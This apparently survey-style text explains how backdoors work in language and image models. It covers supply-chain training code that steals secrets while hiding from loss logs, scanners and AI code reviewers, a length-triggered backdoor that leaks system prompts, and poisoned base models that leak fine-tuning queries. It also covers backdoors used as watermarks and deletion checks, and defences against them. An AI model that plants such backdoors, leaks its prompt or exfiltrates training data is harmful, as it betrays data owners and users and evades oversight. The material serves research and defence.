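*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, published in April 2026, describes an attack that recovers secrets the attacker has never seen, whereas the membership attack tests records the attacker already has. The victim uses their own training scripts on an isolated machine but has to run the downloaded model's code, which contains the backdoor. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model. After deployment, the attacker can read only the text the model generates.

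During fine-tuning, the hidden code looks for text formatted like a secret, such as a phone number, credit card number or password for an online service. It assigns each secret a numbered query and trains the model to answer that query with the secret. A secret may appear only once in the data, so the code repeats this training in later steps. Without the repetition, the recovery rate in one test fell from 99.75% to zero. The code also excludes the extra training from the reported loss, so the training log looks almost normal.

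After deployment, the attacker sends the numbered queries one by one. Language models often produce plausible but false answers, so the code also trains the model to output a short check value calculated from each secret. The attacker discards any answer that doesn't match its check value.

The researchers planted invented secrets in three datasets and used LoRA to fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, matching the share of private data naturally found in the email collection.

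| Fine-tuning data | Planted secrets | Recovered exactly | Loss of performance on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | about 850 | 99.08% | 2.9% |
| Medical questions | about 400 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Programming exercises | about 170 | 98.38% | 1.0% |

These rates are high partly because the total amount of secret text was small. Capacity limits this attack much as it limited Song's. When secrets made up 0.82% of the tokens in the medical data, the recovery rate fell to 17% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 47% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding more secrets reduced the rate faster than making each one longer did.

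The researchers separately tested whether the code could find real private data. In 18,302 emails not used to design the search rules, it found 98.9% of the email addresses, phone numbers and similar items. It also raised many false alarms, especially for postal addresses. The researchers didn't report how many of these real items an attacker could recover from a model, so the figures in the table apply only to planted secrets.

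Four standard scanning tools raised no alerts on the training code, and two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not identify the data theft in any of 30 reviews. However, the researchers asked the models for a general safety review and deliberately didn't mention backdoors. In the review they print, the model rated the unusual handling of gradients as a high risk but mistook it for a clumsy attempt to stabilise training. A reviewer looking for data theft might do better, and the researchers accept that tracing the data through the code by hand could reveal the attack.

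DP-SGD with an epsilon of 4 reduced recovery to zero but removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning. The researchers warn that malicious model code could detect DP-SGD and turn it off. They recommend refusing by default to run code from model suppliers, restricting custom gradient operations and monitoring how much each layer changes during training. A deployed service could also limit query rates and watch for repeated queries with the same structure, since stealing about 850 secrets takes nearly 900 queries.

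Owners can also remove passwords and personal details from the data before fine-tuning. This protects that information no matter who wrote the training code, but the owners must find every secret first. The paper cites a 2026 investigation in which Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

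## Triggers that make models release private data

The code in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* can read each secret while the victim trains. Attackers who only poison data or supply a pretrained model can't do this, because they plant the backdoor before the private text exists or before the victim uses it. They can instead plant a general rule, such as repeating the model's instructions or something from its training data whenever the trigger is present.

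A fixed target output, such as the label "speed limit", tells the attacker nothing new. Suppose the poisoned examples instead teach the model to copy a text *s* that stands earlier in its input. The poisoned part of the training loss becomes

Σ_poisoned −log *p*(*s* | *s*, *x*, trigger),

where *x* is the user's message and *s* differs between examples. No single fixed answer makes this loss small. The model could memorise a few texts separately, but copying is one rule that fits them all, and it also works on texts that the model has never seen.

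### Copying hidden instructions

Companies often give a chatbot a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and usually isn't shown to users. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt. (This is Rui Wen, not the Yuxin Wen of *Privacy Backdoors*.) To plant it, they paired ten common system prompts at random with harmless queries and set each answer to a short standard phrase followed by the system prompt.

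The trigger is the length of the input. The backdoor activates when

*L*(*x*) ≥ τ,

where *L*(*x*) is the number of tokens and τ is a threshold that the attacker chose. A filter that looks for odd words has nothing to find.

Wen and colleagues set τ to 64 and tested system prompts that were not in the training data. The model disclosed the prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. Whenever it produced the standard phrase, the exact prompt followed, so an attacker who sees the phrase can infer that the disclosure is probably real. The attack also worked on prompts made of random letters and digits, though the model copied these less exactly. Because the model couldn't have guessed such strings, this result is the best evidence that it had learned to copy.

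The model can detect length because a transformer has to encode each token's position to keep track of word order. In a related test, researchers used a model with a backdoor that made it assign a particular label to news articles of at least 90 tokens. They gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect. Doubling the distances between positions raised the share of texts given the attacker's label from its natural rate of 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between token positions.

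In the classification tests, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91.43%. That result doesn't apply to prompt disclosure, which may be harder to teach than a single label. Wen and colleagues don't give a minimum number of poisoned examples for prompt disclosure.

The copying rule partly survived further training. After the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model to sort news articles by topic, it still disclosed its system prompt in about 40% of triggered trials. Its accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so the owner would not have noticed a problem from its accuracy. These tests don't show how often an untampered model would reveal its prompt when a user simply asked.

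In another demonstration, an ordinary conversation that grew long enough sometimes activated a similar backdoor and made the model try to send the conversation to an outsider.

### Repeating the victim's fine-tuning data

Unlike a system prompt, fine-tuning data are not in the model's input when the attacker sends a query, so the attacker can recover only what the model has memorised. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, show how the supplier of a base model can recover fine-tuning data with black-box access to the victim's finished chatbot. They target the users' queries rather than the answers, because anyone who has the queries can get good answers from another model, while the queries may be costly to collect or contain private details.

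The supplier starts with 5,000 conversations of their own. They add training examples in which a special instruction names an opening word, such as "What", and the answer is one of the supplier's queries that begins with that word. In other examples, none of the queries begins with the named word, and the answer is a refusal. The supplier then publishes the model, and the victim fine-tunes it on private conversations.

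It isn't obvious why the model would then repeat the victim's queries instead of the supplier's. The reason lies in how many people fine-tune. By default, several popular training tools lower the loss on the whole conversation, including the user's part, so the model also learns to predict what users write. An outsider normally can't see those predictions, because a deployed chatbot writes only the assistant's part. The backdoor gives the outsider a way to get at them. Roughly,

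*p*(assistant writes *q* | trigger, *w*) ≈ *p*(user writes *q* | *q* begins with *w*),

where *q* is a query and *w* is the opening word. Fine-tuning on the victim's conversations changes the right-hand side, and the left-hand side follows.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the two distributions for the word after "Please" in fine-tuned models. The KL divergence between them was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it. Overlap between the datasets can't explain the result either, because the supplier's data contained none of the queries in one victim dataset and only 0.28% of those in the other.

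The experiments covered four base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two victim datasets of 5,000 queries each. One dataset contained general instructions (Dolly), and the other had many financial questions. An attacker who guessed the opening words from public datasets recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. Guessing works because many queries start with the same few words, and in Dolly, 50 opening words covered 88.5% of the queries. An attacker who knew every opening word, and how many queries began with it, recovered 94.9% of the queries from the largest model by generating 200 outputs for each query, or a million in all.

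A supplier may not know which chatbots use its model. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an ordinary backdoor, whose trigger produces a fixed output, to identify chatbots built on it. After fine-tuning, the trigger produced the expected output in 99% of trials on one model and 81% on another.

LoRA greatly weakened the membership attack in *Privacy Backdoors*, but it had little effect on extraction for Qwen2.5-7B and only a moderate effect for Llama3.1-8B. Longer fine-tuning made extraction more accurate, even though clean training can erase an ordinary backdoor. Each extra pass helps the model memorise the private queries, and the victim's data contain nothing like the special instruction.

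The attack fails if the victim computes the loss only on the answers. On Dolly, this change reduced the average match between an output and the closest real query from 29.8% to 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they examined was satisfactory. That seems too pessimistic given this result, although they didn't measure whether the change makes the model less useful. DP-SGD also stopped the extraction, but in a test on mathematics problems it reduced accuracy from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, even with an epsilon as high as 100.

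### Telling real queries from invented ones

This attacker has no check values like those in the secret-stealing attack, but repetition can help them separate memorised queries from invented ones. Suppose half of the model's outputs for "What" come from 40 equally likely memorised queries, and the other half are invented queries that rarely recur. In 2,000 outputs, each memorised query would appear about 25 times, while most invented ones would appear once.

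The refusals that the supplier trained into the model are a further clue. Zhang and colleagues combine both signals in a score for each opening word:

score(*w*) = α × (share of outputs that are not refusals) + (1 − α) × (share taken by the most common output).

They set α to 0.6 and keep a word if its score is above 0.6. If 10% of the outputs are refusals, the first part of the score is 0.54, so the most common output must make up more than 15% of the total for the word to be kept. In a test with 100 real opening words and 100 false ones, this method was right about 80% of the time on Dolly and 70% on the financial data. Its accuracy on the most common words was usually above 90%.

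The score filters opening words, not individual queries. The attacker tried up to 300 candidate words and drew 2,000 outputs for each one that passed the filter, and a query counts toward the 76.3% if it appears anywhere in those outputs. Even when the researchers supplied real opening words, the average output from most backdoored models matched a real query over only 20% to 50% of its length. The attacker therefore gets most of the real queries, mixed in with many that are partly or wholly invented. This may be good enough for training a rival model, but someone looking for one customer's details would have more trouble telling which outputs are real.

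### What an untampered model gives away

Zhang and colleagues also gave the special instruction to models that had no backdoor. On Dolly, an untampered Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 9.1% of the fine-tuning queries word for word, which amounts to several hundred queries. The backdoored version reproduced 39.6%, more than four times as many.

This comparison may overstate the backdoor's advantage, because the attack on the untampered model consists only of asking for the data. A cleverer method might recover more. Zhang and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2023), who extracted pretraining data from production chatbots without a backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues argue that existing extraction methods don't fit their setting, where the attacker sees only the assistant's answers and has no candidate texts to test.

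A backdoor also lets the attacker hide most of the leak from anyone who doesn't know the trigger. With a meaningless phrase as the trigger, the supplier recovered 35.9% of the queries. A plain request to the same model recovered 6.2%, not much more than the 4.6% it recovered from an untampered model.

Suppliers can also increase leakage without any trigger. In *PreCurious*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on text similar to the victim's before publishing the model. The model then had less general material to learn during the victim's fine-tuning, so it began memorising individual records sooner. This works if the victim trains for a fixed number of passes. If the victim instead stops once the model reaches a certain quality, the supplier shrinks some of the weights so that the model starts out worse. The victim then trains for longer, going over each record more times.

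The attacker needs the fine-tuned model's loss on any text they submit, which a chatbot that returns only words doesn't provide. They also need auxiliary text from the same source as the victim's data, and in the main tests they had as much of it as the victim had. To extract data, they generate many texts and rank them by

loss in the fine-tuned model − loss in a reference model.

A strongly negative number means the text became much more likely during fine-tuning. Like shadow models, the reference model corrects for text that is easy to predict.

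The same score works for membership inference. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA, honest model | LoRA, altered model | All weights trained, honest model | All weights trained, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3.1% | 17.4% | 14.2% | 30.2% |
| PubMed medical text | 26.6% | 52.7% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Penn Treebank financial text | 36.7% | 98.0% | 66.5% | 100% |

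This is a fairer comparison than the medical test in *Privacy Backdoors*, because the attacker on the unaltered model also had a reference model trained on the auxiliary text. On all three datasets, the alteration raised the detection rate by a larger factor with LoRA than with full training, which supports the idea that tampering adds most when the unaltered model leaks least. Without a reference model, however, the alteration added almost nothing. In a test on the Enron emails with small added layers, a loss threshold had an AUC of about 0.55 on both the altered and the unaltered model.

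For extraction, Liu and colleagues report that less frequently duplicated passages from the private data appeared about ten times as often among the filtered outputs. They also recovered three email addresses from a model that the victim had fine-tuned with differential privacy at an epsilon of 0.05, and none when the victim started from a model that had not been tampered with. The attacker took the context around each address from a published copy of the data with the personal details removed.

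The claim about email addresses calls for caution because an epsilon of 0.05 limits one record's effect on the probabilities to a factor of about 1.05. An address that occurred in only one record could hardly have leaked. The three addresses probably occurred in many records, or the attacker's other information already made them likely. The guarantee for single records weakens when many records contain the same secret, and across 50 records the factor grows to about 12.

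### A trigger that works as an index

An attacker whose code runs during the victim's training can make the model memorise chosen examples, rather than relying on what it happens to memorise. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024), the code selects training examples and gives each piece of them an address. The trigger encodes an address, and the model outputs the piece stored there. Unlike a copying rule, this mapping covers only the examples the code selected.

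An image classifier seems a poor tool for this, because it returns scores for labels, not pictures. But a classifier with 100 labels returns 100 numbers, and the attacker can read them as the brightness of a 10 by 10 patch. The tampered training objective is

total loss = classification loss + λ × (difference between the scores and the patch),

where the second term applies only to triggered inputs and λ sets its weight.

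For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-100, nine such patches in a 3 by 3 grid cover nearly the whole picture. Each patch has separate red, green and blue values, so one photograph takes 9 × 3 = 27 queries. Within a class, the address of a piece is

address = *l* + 9*c* + 27*i*,

where *l* is the patch (0 to 8), *c* is the colour (0 to 2) and *i* is the number of the photograph, counting from 0. Suppose the attacker wants the green values (*c* = 1) of the middle patch (*l* = 4) in the third photograph of a whale (*i* = 2). The address is 4 + 9 + 54 = 67 in the class "whale". Address 68 holds the next patch, and the fourth photograph starts at 81. The trigger that worked best shows the class, photograph, patch and colour as separate visual patterns instead of one combined number, but the attacker steps through them in the same way.

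Song and colleagues needed about 2,000 queries to recover one rough grey picture, because they read only the predicted label each time. Reading all 100 scores instead recovers a colour picture in 27 queries, but the service has to return numerical scores.

How many pictures a model can store depends heavily on its architecture. A vision transformer stored 5,000 CIFAR-100 photographs with an average structural similarity of 0.915 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The backdoor lowered its accuracy from 71.4% to 62.2%, a drop that an owner could easily notice. VGG-16, a convolutional network, stored only 200, with a similarity of 0.72, and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Models that output whole images are more vulnerable. A model that marks regions in brain scans stored its entire dataset of about 3,000 scans, and its performance fell by about 4%.

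The attacker can also use the index to check whether a picture is real. Luzon and colleagues found that addresses outside the stored range return noise, so an attacker can count upwards until the pictures stop. A clear picture is therefore good evidence of a stored one, though the researchers don't claim an absolute guarantee. When they stored too many handwritten digits, the model began to return the average digit of each class, which looks like a real record but isn't one.

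The same idea works on language models, with one query to retrieve each text. Luzon and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 783 million parameters, using poisoned examples for 30% of every batch. They tried to retrieve 10,000 samples from a dataset of programming exercises, and another AI model judged 96% of the results similar to the originals. Each query contains only the trigger and an address, so the model couldn't have derived the right program from the query.

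General instructions and answers were much harder to recover. Judged by similarity of meaning, 20% of the texts came back as near-perfect copies when the researchers stored 1,000 of them, and 27% when they stored 5,000. The model also returned text for the other addresses, so an attacker without the originals would find it hard to tell which texts were accurate.

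## Backdoors that data owners plant to find out whether their data was used

A photographer who publishes pictures online may later suspect that a company trained a model on them. The company keeps its training data private, so the photographer can only query the finished model. Hu, Salcic and colleagues propose a test for this situation in *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (2022). The owner plants a backdoor in their own data before publishing it, then checks whether the suspect model has learned the backdoor:

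1. The owner stamps a trigger on some of their records, as in BadNets, and changes the labels of those records to a target label. They publish the marked records along with the rest.
2. The company trains a classifier, with or without the owner's records.
3. The owner puts the trigger on *m* new inputs, sends them to the classifier and counts the *hits*, meaning the inputs that receive the target label.

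### How many hits are enough

An innocent classifier will also produce some hits by chance. Let *P* be the probability that the suspect model gives the target label to a triggered input, and let β be the same probability for a model that never saw the marks. The owner compares two hypotheses:

H₀: *P* ≤ β and H₁: *P* > β.

Hu and colleagues set β to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. If α is the share of queries that are hits, the owner can reject H₀ and accuse the company when

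√(*m* − 1) (α − β) − *t* √(α − α²) > 0.

The first term grows with the number of queries and with the excess over chance. The second term accounts for luck. Each query counts as 1 or 0, so the variance of the results is about α − α². The value of *t* comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the chosen confidence level. It is 1.699 for 30 queries and 95% confidence.

Suppose the owner sends 30 queries to a model with ten classes, so β is 0.1. With 8 hits, α is 0.267 and the first term (0.898) exceeds the second (0.751), so the owner can reject H₀. With 7 hits, the first term (0.7180) is slightly smaller than the second (0.7187), so the test fails. The exact threshold is 23.35%, and 7 hits out of 30 is 23.33%. Hu and colleagues round the threshold to 23.3%, so 7 hits would wrongly pass.

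The owner can also use the binomial distribution to calculate the exact chance that an innocent model produces a given number of hits. An innocent model with a 10% hit rate produces 7 or more hits in about 2.6% of tests and 8 or more in about 0.8%, so 7 hits would be enough for 95% confidence. The t-test is an approximation that is stricter in this case, and the exact calculation is just as easy.

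### Results on photographs, places and purchases

Hu and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs, and on two datasets of yes-or-no features. Location-30 records the places people visited, and Purchase-100 records what they bought. The trigger was a faint white square, 3 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of the photographs, and a fixed pattern in the last 20 features of the other two datasets.

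| Dataset | Marked records | Success rate needed with 30 queries | Model trained on the marks | Model not trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 | 23.3% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Location-30 | 8 of 4,008 | 14.4% | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| Purchase-100 | 157 of 157,859 | 10.8% | 87.2% | 0.1% |

(The tables in the paper give 14.1% for Location-30 and 10.7% for Purchase-100, but the formula gives the values above.)

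The attack success rates in the table aren't multiples of 1/30, so they must be averages over more than one set of 30 queries. At a true rate of 39.6%, a single test would still fail by chance about 5% of the time, because the owner would get fewer than 8 hits. The rate also depended on the target label. With one of the other labels, it was 26.6% on CIFAR-10, and an owner with 30 queries would fail to detect the company's use of the data in 43% of tests.

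Some triggers were too small for the model to learn. On CIFAR-10, a square 2 pixels wide had a success rate of 0.5%, while one 4 pixels wide reached 53.9%. On Purchase-100, triggers of one and five features had rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, while one of ten features reached 70.1%. On Location-30, a single feature had a rate of only 1.7%. Five features reached 15.1%, which is above the threshold, but a single test with 30 queries would still fail slightly more than half the time. An owner can't fix a weak trigger after publishing the data, so they would need to try it on their own model first.

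### What a positive result proves

If the test works as intended, a positive result shows that the model was trained on at least some of the marked records. It doesn't show whether any particular unmarked record was used, and Goto and colleagues found that ordinary visible triggers didn't help identify which ones were. If the company copied a whole album, it probably used the unmarked pictures too, but that depends on how it collects data. The test also doesn't show whether the company copied the pictures itself or bought them from someone else.

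Hu and colleagues suggest that owners with too few records could pool them and use the same trigger. A positive result would show that the company used records from the pool, but not whose records it used.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The company may not have used the data, or it may have used the data but removed the mark or relabelled the marked records. The model may also have trained on the marked records without learning the mark.

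### Marks that keep the correct label

Hu's method relies on wrong labels, which the company may notice when it inspects the data. It also fails if the company labels the pictures itself, because the company would label a marked picture of a dog "dog", even if the owner had labelled it "cat".

In *Hide in Plain Sight*, Chen and colleagues use clean-label poisoning instead, so every marked picture keeps its correct label. The owner optimises the trigger in advance to make it easier for a model to learn. The owner can also strengthen the trigger when querying the model, since companies inspect queries less often than training data. In the one-weight model, suppose training has given the trigger a weight of 2 and an ordinary input has a score of −4 for the target. The trigger raises the target's probability to 12% at normal strength and to 88% at three times that strength. Chen and colleagues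 then apply Hu's t-test. A stronger trigger may also affect innocent models more, so the owner should measure β at the strength used in the queries.

*X-Mark* (2026) marks medical images while keeping their labels correct. Its test checks whether adding the mark to an image raises the probability of the target class. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) considers unlabeled datasets, which developers use for *contrastive learning*. This trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly. The owner still needs to know the class of a few images. They mark images from one class, then put the trigger on images from other classes and query the model with them.

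### When an innocent model fails the test

The 5% limit on false accusations holds only if β is right. Hu and colleagues say that an innocent model's true rate is far below chance. This is correct for Location-30 and Purchase-100, but on CIFAR-10 the rate was 9.9%, almost exactly chance, probably because a tenth of the test photographs belonged to the target class and the model labeled them correctly. A model that failed to learn the 2-pixel trigger should have behaved like an innocent one, yet its rate was 0.5%, presumably because that test left out the target class. The owner's choice of test images can therefore change the baseline about twentyfold.

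The test can often accuse innocent companies if their models give triggered pictures the target label more often than chance. Suppose the trigger looks a little like part of a truck, and an innocent model labels 20% of triggered pictures "truck". It would then produce 8 or more hits out of 30 in about 24% of tests, compared with 0.8% at the chance rate of 10%.

More queries don't solve this problem, because they all use the same trigger and target label. A model that wasn't trained on the owner's data might still label almost every image with a particular patch as "truck". If the owner chose the target label at random from ten, there would be a one in ten chance of choosing "truck", and the owner would then get nearly 30 hits out of 30. Under the formula, this would count as overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on the data, although all the hits come from the same reaction to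 the patch.

One remedy is to measure the baseline on real models. *DeepTracer* (2025), which marks models instead of datasets, sets its threshold at a 20% success rate after testing many marked and unmarked models. Another is to compare the real trigger with decoys, as *State Backdoor* (2026) does for datasets that train robots to act on images and instructions. The owner marks some training episodes with a particular position of the robot's joints, then queries the trained model with many candidate positions. A model trained without the marked episodes should not favour the real position over the decoys. In models trained with them, the real position ranked first 97.3% of the time on average over five datasets. The mark weakened as the researchers fine-tuned the model further.

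Two data owners could happen to choose the same mark. Hu and colleagues put the chance at about one in a million if the mark is a random pattern of 20 yes-or-no features. But their trigger for CIFAR-10 was a white square in the corner of the image, which another owner could easily choose too.

### Dataset watermarks that cause unpredictable errors

Publishers of open datasets can use the same technique to find out whether someone broke the licence, for example by training a commercial model on data released for research. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposed marking such datasets with ordinary triggers, including the one from BadNets. But anyone who learns the trigger can then manipulate every model trained on the dataset, including those of users who follow the licence.

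Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, try to reduce this danger by removing the target label. In the simpler version, the owner stamps a trigger on 10% of the images and gives each one a random label. The model learns to misclassify triggered images, but nobody can choose which wrong label it will give.

Since there is no target label to count, the owner looks at the correct label instead. They query the model with each test image twice, once with the trigger and once without, and compare the probabilities it gives to the correct label:

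H₀: *P*_plain = *P*_triggered + τ and H₁: *P*_plain > *P*_triggered + τ.

Li and colleagues set the margin τ to 0.25, so the trigger has to lower the probability by clearly more than 25 percentage points. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on the marked data, the average drop was 76 points, with a *p-value* of 10⁻³⁶. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if H₀ were true. For a model that was not trained on the marked data, the drop was 0.2 points, with a p-value of 1.

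This test compares the model's output on each image with and without the trigger, so it doesn't need to assume a chance rate. The margin also keeps the test from flagging an innocent model whose output the trigger changes slightly. It has to be wide enough to cover such changes. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger of a second version lowered an innocent model's probabilities by 14 points.

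The second version keeps every label correct and uses a different, nearly invisible trigger for each image. The evidence is weaker but still clear, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴ on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on the ImageNet images. Honest users also get a considerably less accurate model. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.5% to 87.0%, while the version with random labels reduced it to 90.6%.

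Li and colleagues' watermark can still do harm, although they call it harmless. An attacker who knows the trigger can make the model misread a stop sign, but can no longer choose to have it read as a speed-limit sign. The marks were also hard to remove, and both versions still had success rates above 55% after fine-tuning.

### Winter Soldier: secrets that never appear in the training text

A text owner could hide a secret sentence in their text and later check whether a language model can complete the sentence. The company that trained the model could defeat this check by blocking any output that repeats its training text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by teaching the model a secret that appears nowhere in the training data.

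The secret consists of a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. The owner writes other texts whose effect on training imitates the effect of the secret. As with fine-tuning and backdoors, a training step on one text lowers the loss on another if their gradients point in similar directions. The owner therefore takes a model they have trained themselves and searches for texts that maximise

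cos(∇*L*_secret, ∇*L*_poison).

Here *L*_secret is the loss on the secret response after the secret prompt, and *L*_poison is the ordinary loss on the text that the owner will publish. The owner then scatters these texts through the dataset. Training on the dataset moves a company's model towards the secret response, even though the data doesn't contain the secret.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The owner drew these tokens at random from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, so for an innocent model the probability for each one is

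20 / *V*.

This holds whatever the model tends to predict, because the random choice was independent of the model. With the vocabulary of 49,136 tokens that Bouaziz and colleagues used, the probability is about 0.04%. A model that wasn't trained on the data would have two or more tokens of a five-token response among its predictions about once in 600,000 tests, and all five about once in 10¹⁷. This guarantee is much stronger than that of Hu's method, which uses the same target label for every query.

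Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens came from the owner's special texts. With four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value for the largest model was about 10⁻⁵⁵, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the best alternative method they tested. The model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. In a test with one secret, the signal was still visible when the special texts made up 0.001% of the tokens.

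Larger models learned the secrets more easily. Using a larger model to write the texts also helps the owner. When the target model had 135 million parameters, texts written with a model of the same size gave a p-value of 0.0008, while texts written with the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

It is less clear whether an owner could do this to a commercial model. The largest model in these experiments was trained on 10 billion tokens, and 0.005% of that is 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of several novels. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same share would be 500 million tokens. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, so an owner might not need to plant that much text, but *Winter Soldier* doesn't test whether this finding applies to indirect secrets.

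The company can also easily filter out the special texts, because they read like gibberish. A standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The owner needs the company's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and enough computing power to train a language model. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open whether the secrets survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

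### Backdoors as model watermarks

A developer who sells or publishes a model can mark the model itself, in case someone copies it and presents it as their own. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) do this with 100 abstract images, each with a random label. The developer trains the model on these images along with the normal data, then tests a suspect model by asking it to label them.

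The marked models gave the chosen label for all 100 images. Unmarked models did so for 7% of them on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images was about the same with and without the mark. Because each image has its own random label, an unmarked model's bias toward one class can't produce many matches. Chance is therefore a much safer baseline here than in Hu's test.

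Anybody could falsely claim to own a model by feeding it 100 unusual images, recording its answers and presenting the images and answers as a secret key. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues require the developer to publish a cryptographic *commitment* in advance, which hides the images and labels but stops the developer from changing them later. A public timestamp shows that the developer chose them before seeing the suspect model.

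Committing to test inputs in advance doesn't stop every false claim. *SWAP* (2025) describes an accuser who designs the inputs so that independently developed models will also pass the test. A judge could guard against this by requiring randomly drawn labels or by checking that unrelated models fail.

When Adi and colleagues fine-tuned models in four different ways, marks that the developer had included from the start of training largely survived, while marks added to a finished model were weaker and sometimes mostly disappeared. This difference helps in disputes, because if a thief added a second mark to a stolen model, later fine-tuning would probably remove it and leave the original. The researchers also adapted a marked CIFAR-10 model to a different set of photographs. After they put the original output layer back, which the test required, the model still gave the chosen label for 72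 of the 100 trigger images.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also requires the tester to swap part of the model, which here controls a robot. The tester first checks that the robot still performs its tasks, then replaces one component with a secret version that reveals the mark. This requires more access than sending queries.

### Checking whether a company deleted the data

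European and Californian laws give people a right to have their data erased. If a company has trained a model on the data, deleting the original files doesn't remove the data's effect on the model. *Machine unlearning* is meant to remove that effect, either by retraining the model without the data or by adjusting the model's weights.

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses backdoors to check whether a company has deleted users' data when asked. Each participating user marks half of their records with their own random trigger and target label before uploading them. After requesting deletion, the user queries the model with inputs that contain the trigger. The null hypothesis is that the company deleted the data. If the model returns the target label for many of these inputs, that is evidence that the company didn't.

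The user can measure both success rates that the test needs. They query the model soon after training to see how well the mark works. To estimate the rate after deletion, they query it with a trigger they never uploaded, instead of assuming that the rate equals chance. On AG News, a collection of articles in four categories, this rate was 26.5%, slightly above the 25% expected by chance.

| Dataset | Trigger's success rate, data kept | Data deleted | Data kept, company uses a backdoor defence |
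|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 95.6% | 11.0% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet | 93.9% | 0.1% | 85.2% |
| AG News | 95.6% | 26.5% | not tested |

In these tests, 5% of users took part. To limit false accusations to 0.1% with a CIFAR-10 model, a user needs at least 9 hits out of 30 before accusing the company of keeping the data. The calculated chance that a company that kept the data would score lower and escape was 4 × 10⁻²⁴ without a defence and about one in seven million with the Neural Cleanse defence. These figures assume that a user's mark works at the average rate, but some users' marks could be much weaker.

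Sommer's results are also relevant to whether a company could remove the marks in Hu's test. Hu and colleagues expected that owners could overcome such defences with better backdoors, but they didn't test any. They also argued that differential privacy wouldn't help the company, because the owner marks many records. They are right about the formal guarantee, but training with differential privacy might still weaken a mark in practice.

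A deletion check is most convincing when it shows that a company did nothing to remove the data. If the trigger stops working, the company may have deleted the data, or later training or a backdoor defence may have erased the trigger's effect. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest company can pass backdoor checks while its model keeps the information that should have been removed.

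The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes the opposite check, in which the backdoor stays inactive until the company removes the records it was asked to delete. A company that removes the records but also runs a backdoor defence could then be falsely accused of keeping them, because the defence would erase the backdoor that shows they were removed.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that changed outputs are poor evidence of deletion in general, because the company can change the answers while leaving the model's internal processing of the data intact. In their experiments, this deception fooled output-based checks about 97% of the time.

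The proposed method compares the model's internal activations before and after the deletion. It measures four kinds of change, such as how far a record's representation moves and whether it keeps the same nearest neighbours. Because any update to a model shifts its activations somewhat, the method then checks whether the deleted records changed more than similar records that the company was allowed to keep. It shuffles the "deleted" and "kept" labels many times to estimate what chance alone would produce, and at least two of the four measures have to stand out from that estimate. The method's average accuracy was 95% to 99%, depending on the kind of request, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. However, the verifier has to run both the old and the new model in a system that reports their activations faithfully, so someone who can only send queries can't use the method.

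## How backdoors are detected and removed

A defender's ability to learn about a backdoor depends on what they can examine. A developer who fine-tunes a model on outside data can check that data before training. Someone who downloads a finished model has its weights and sometimes the model it came from, while a customer of an online service can only send queries.

### Filtering the training data

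Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score every training example before fine-tuning a language model:

1. They compute the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the model's final layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The gradient is a matrix, and they keep an eighth of its rows and columns to save time.
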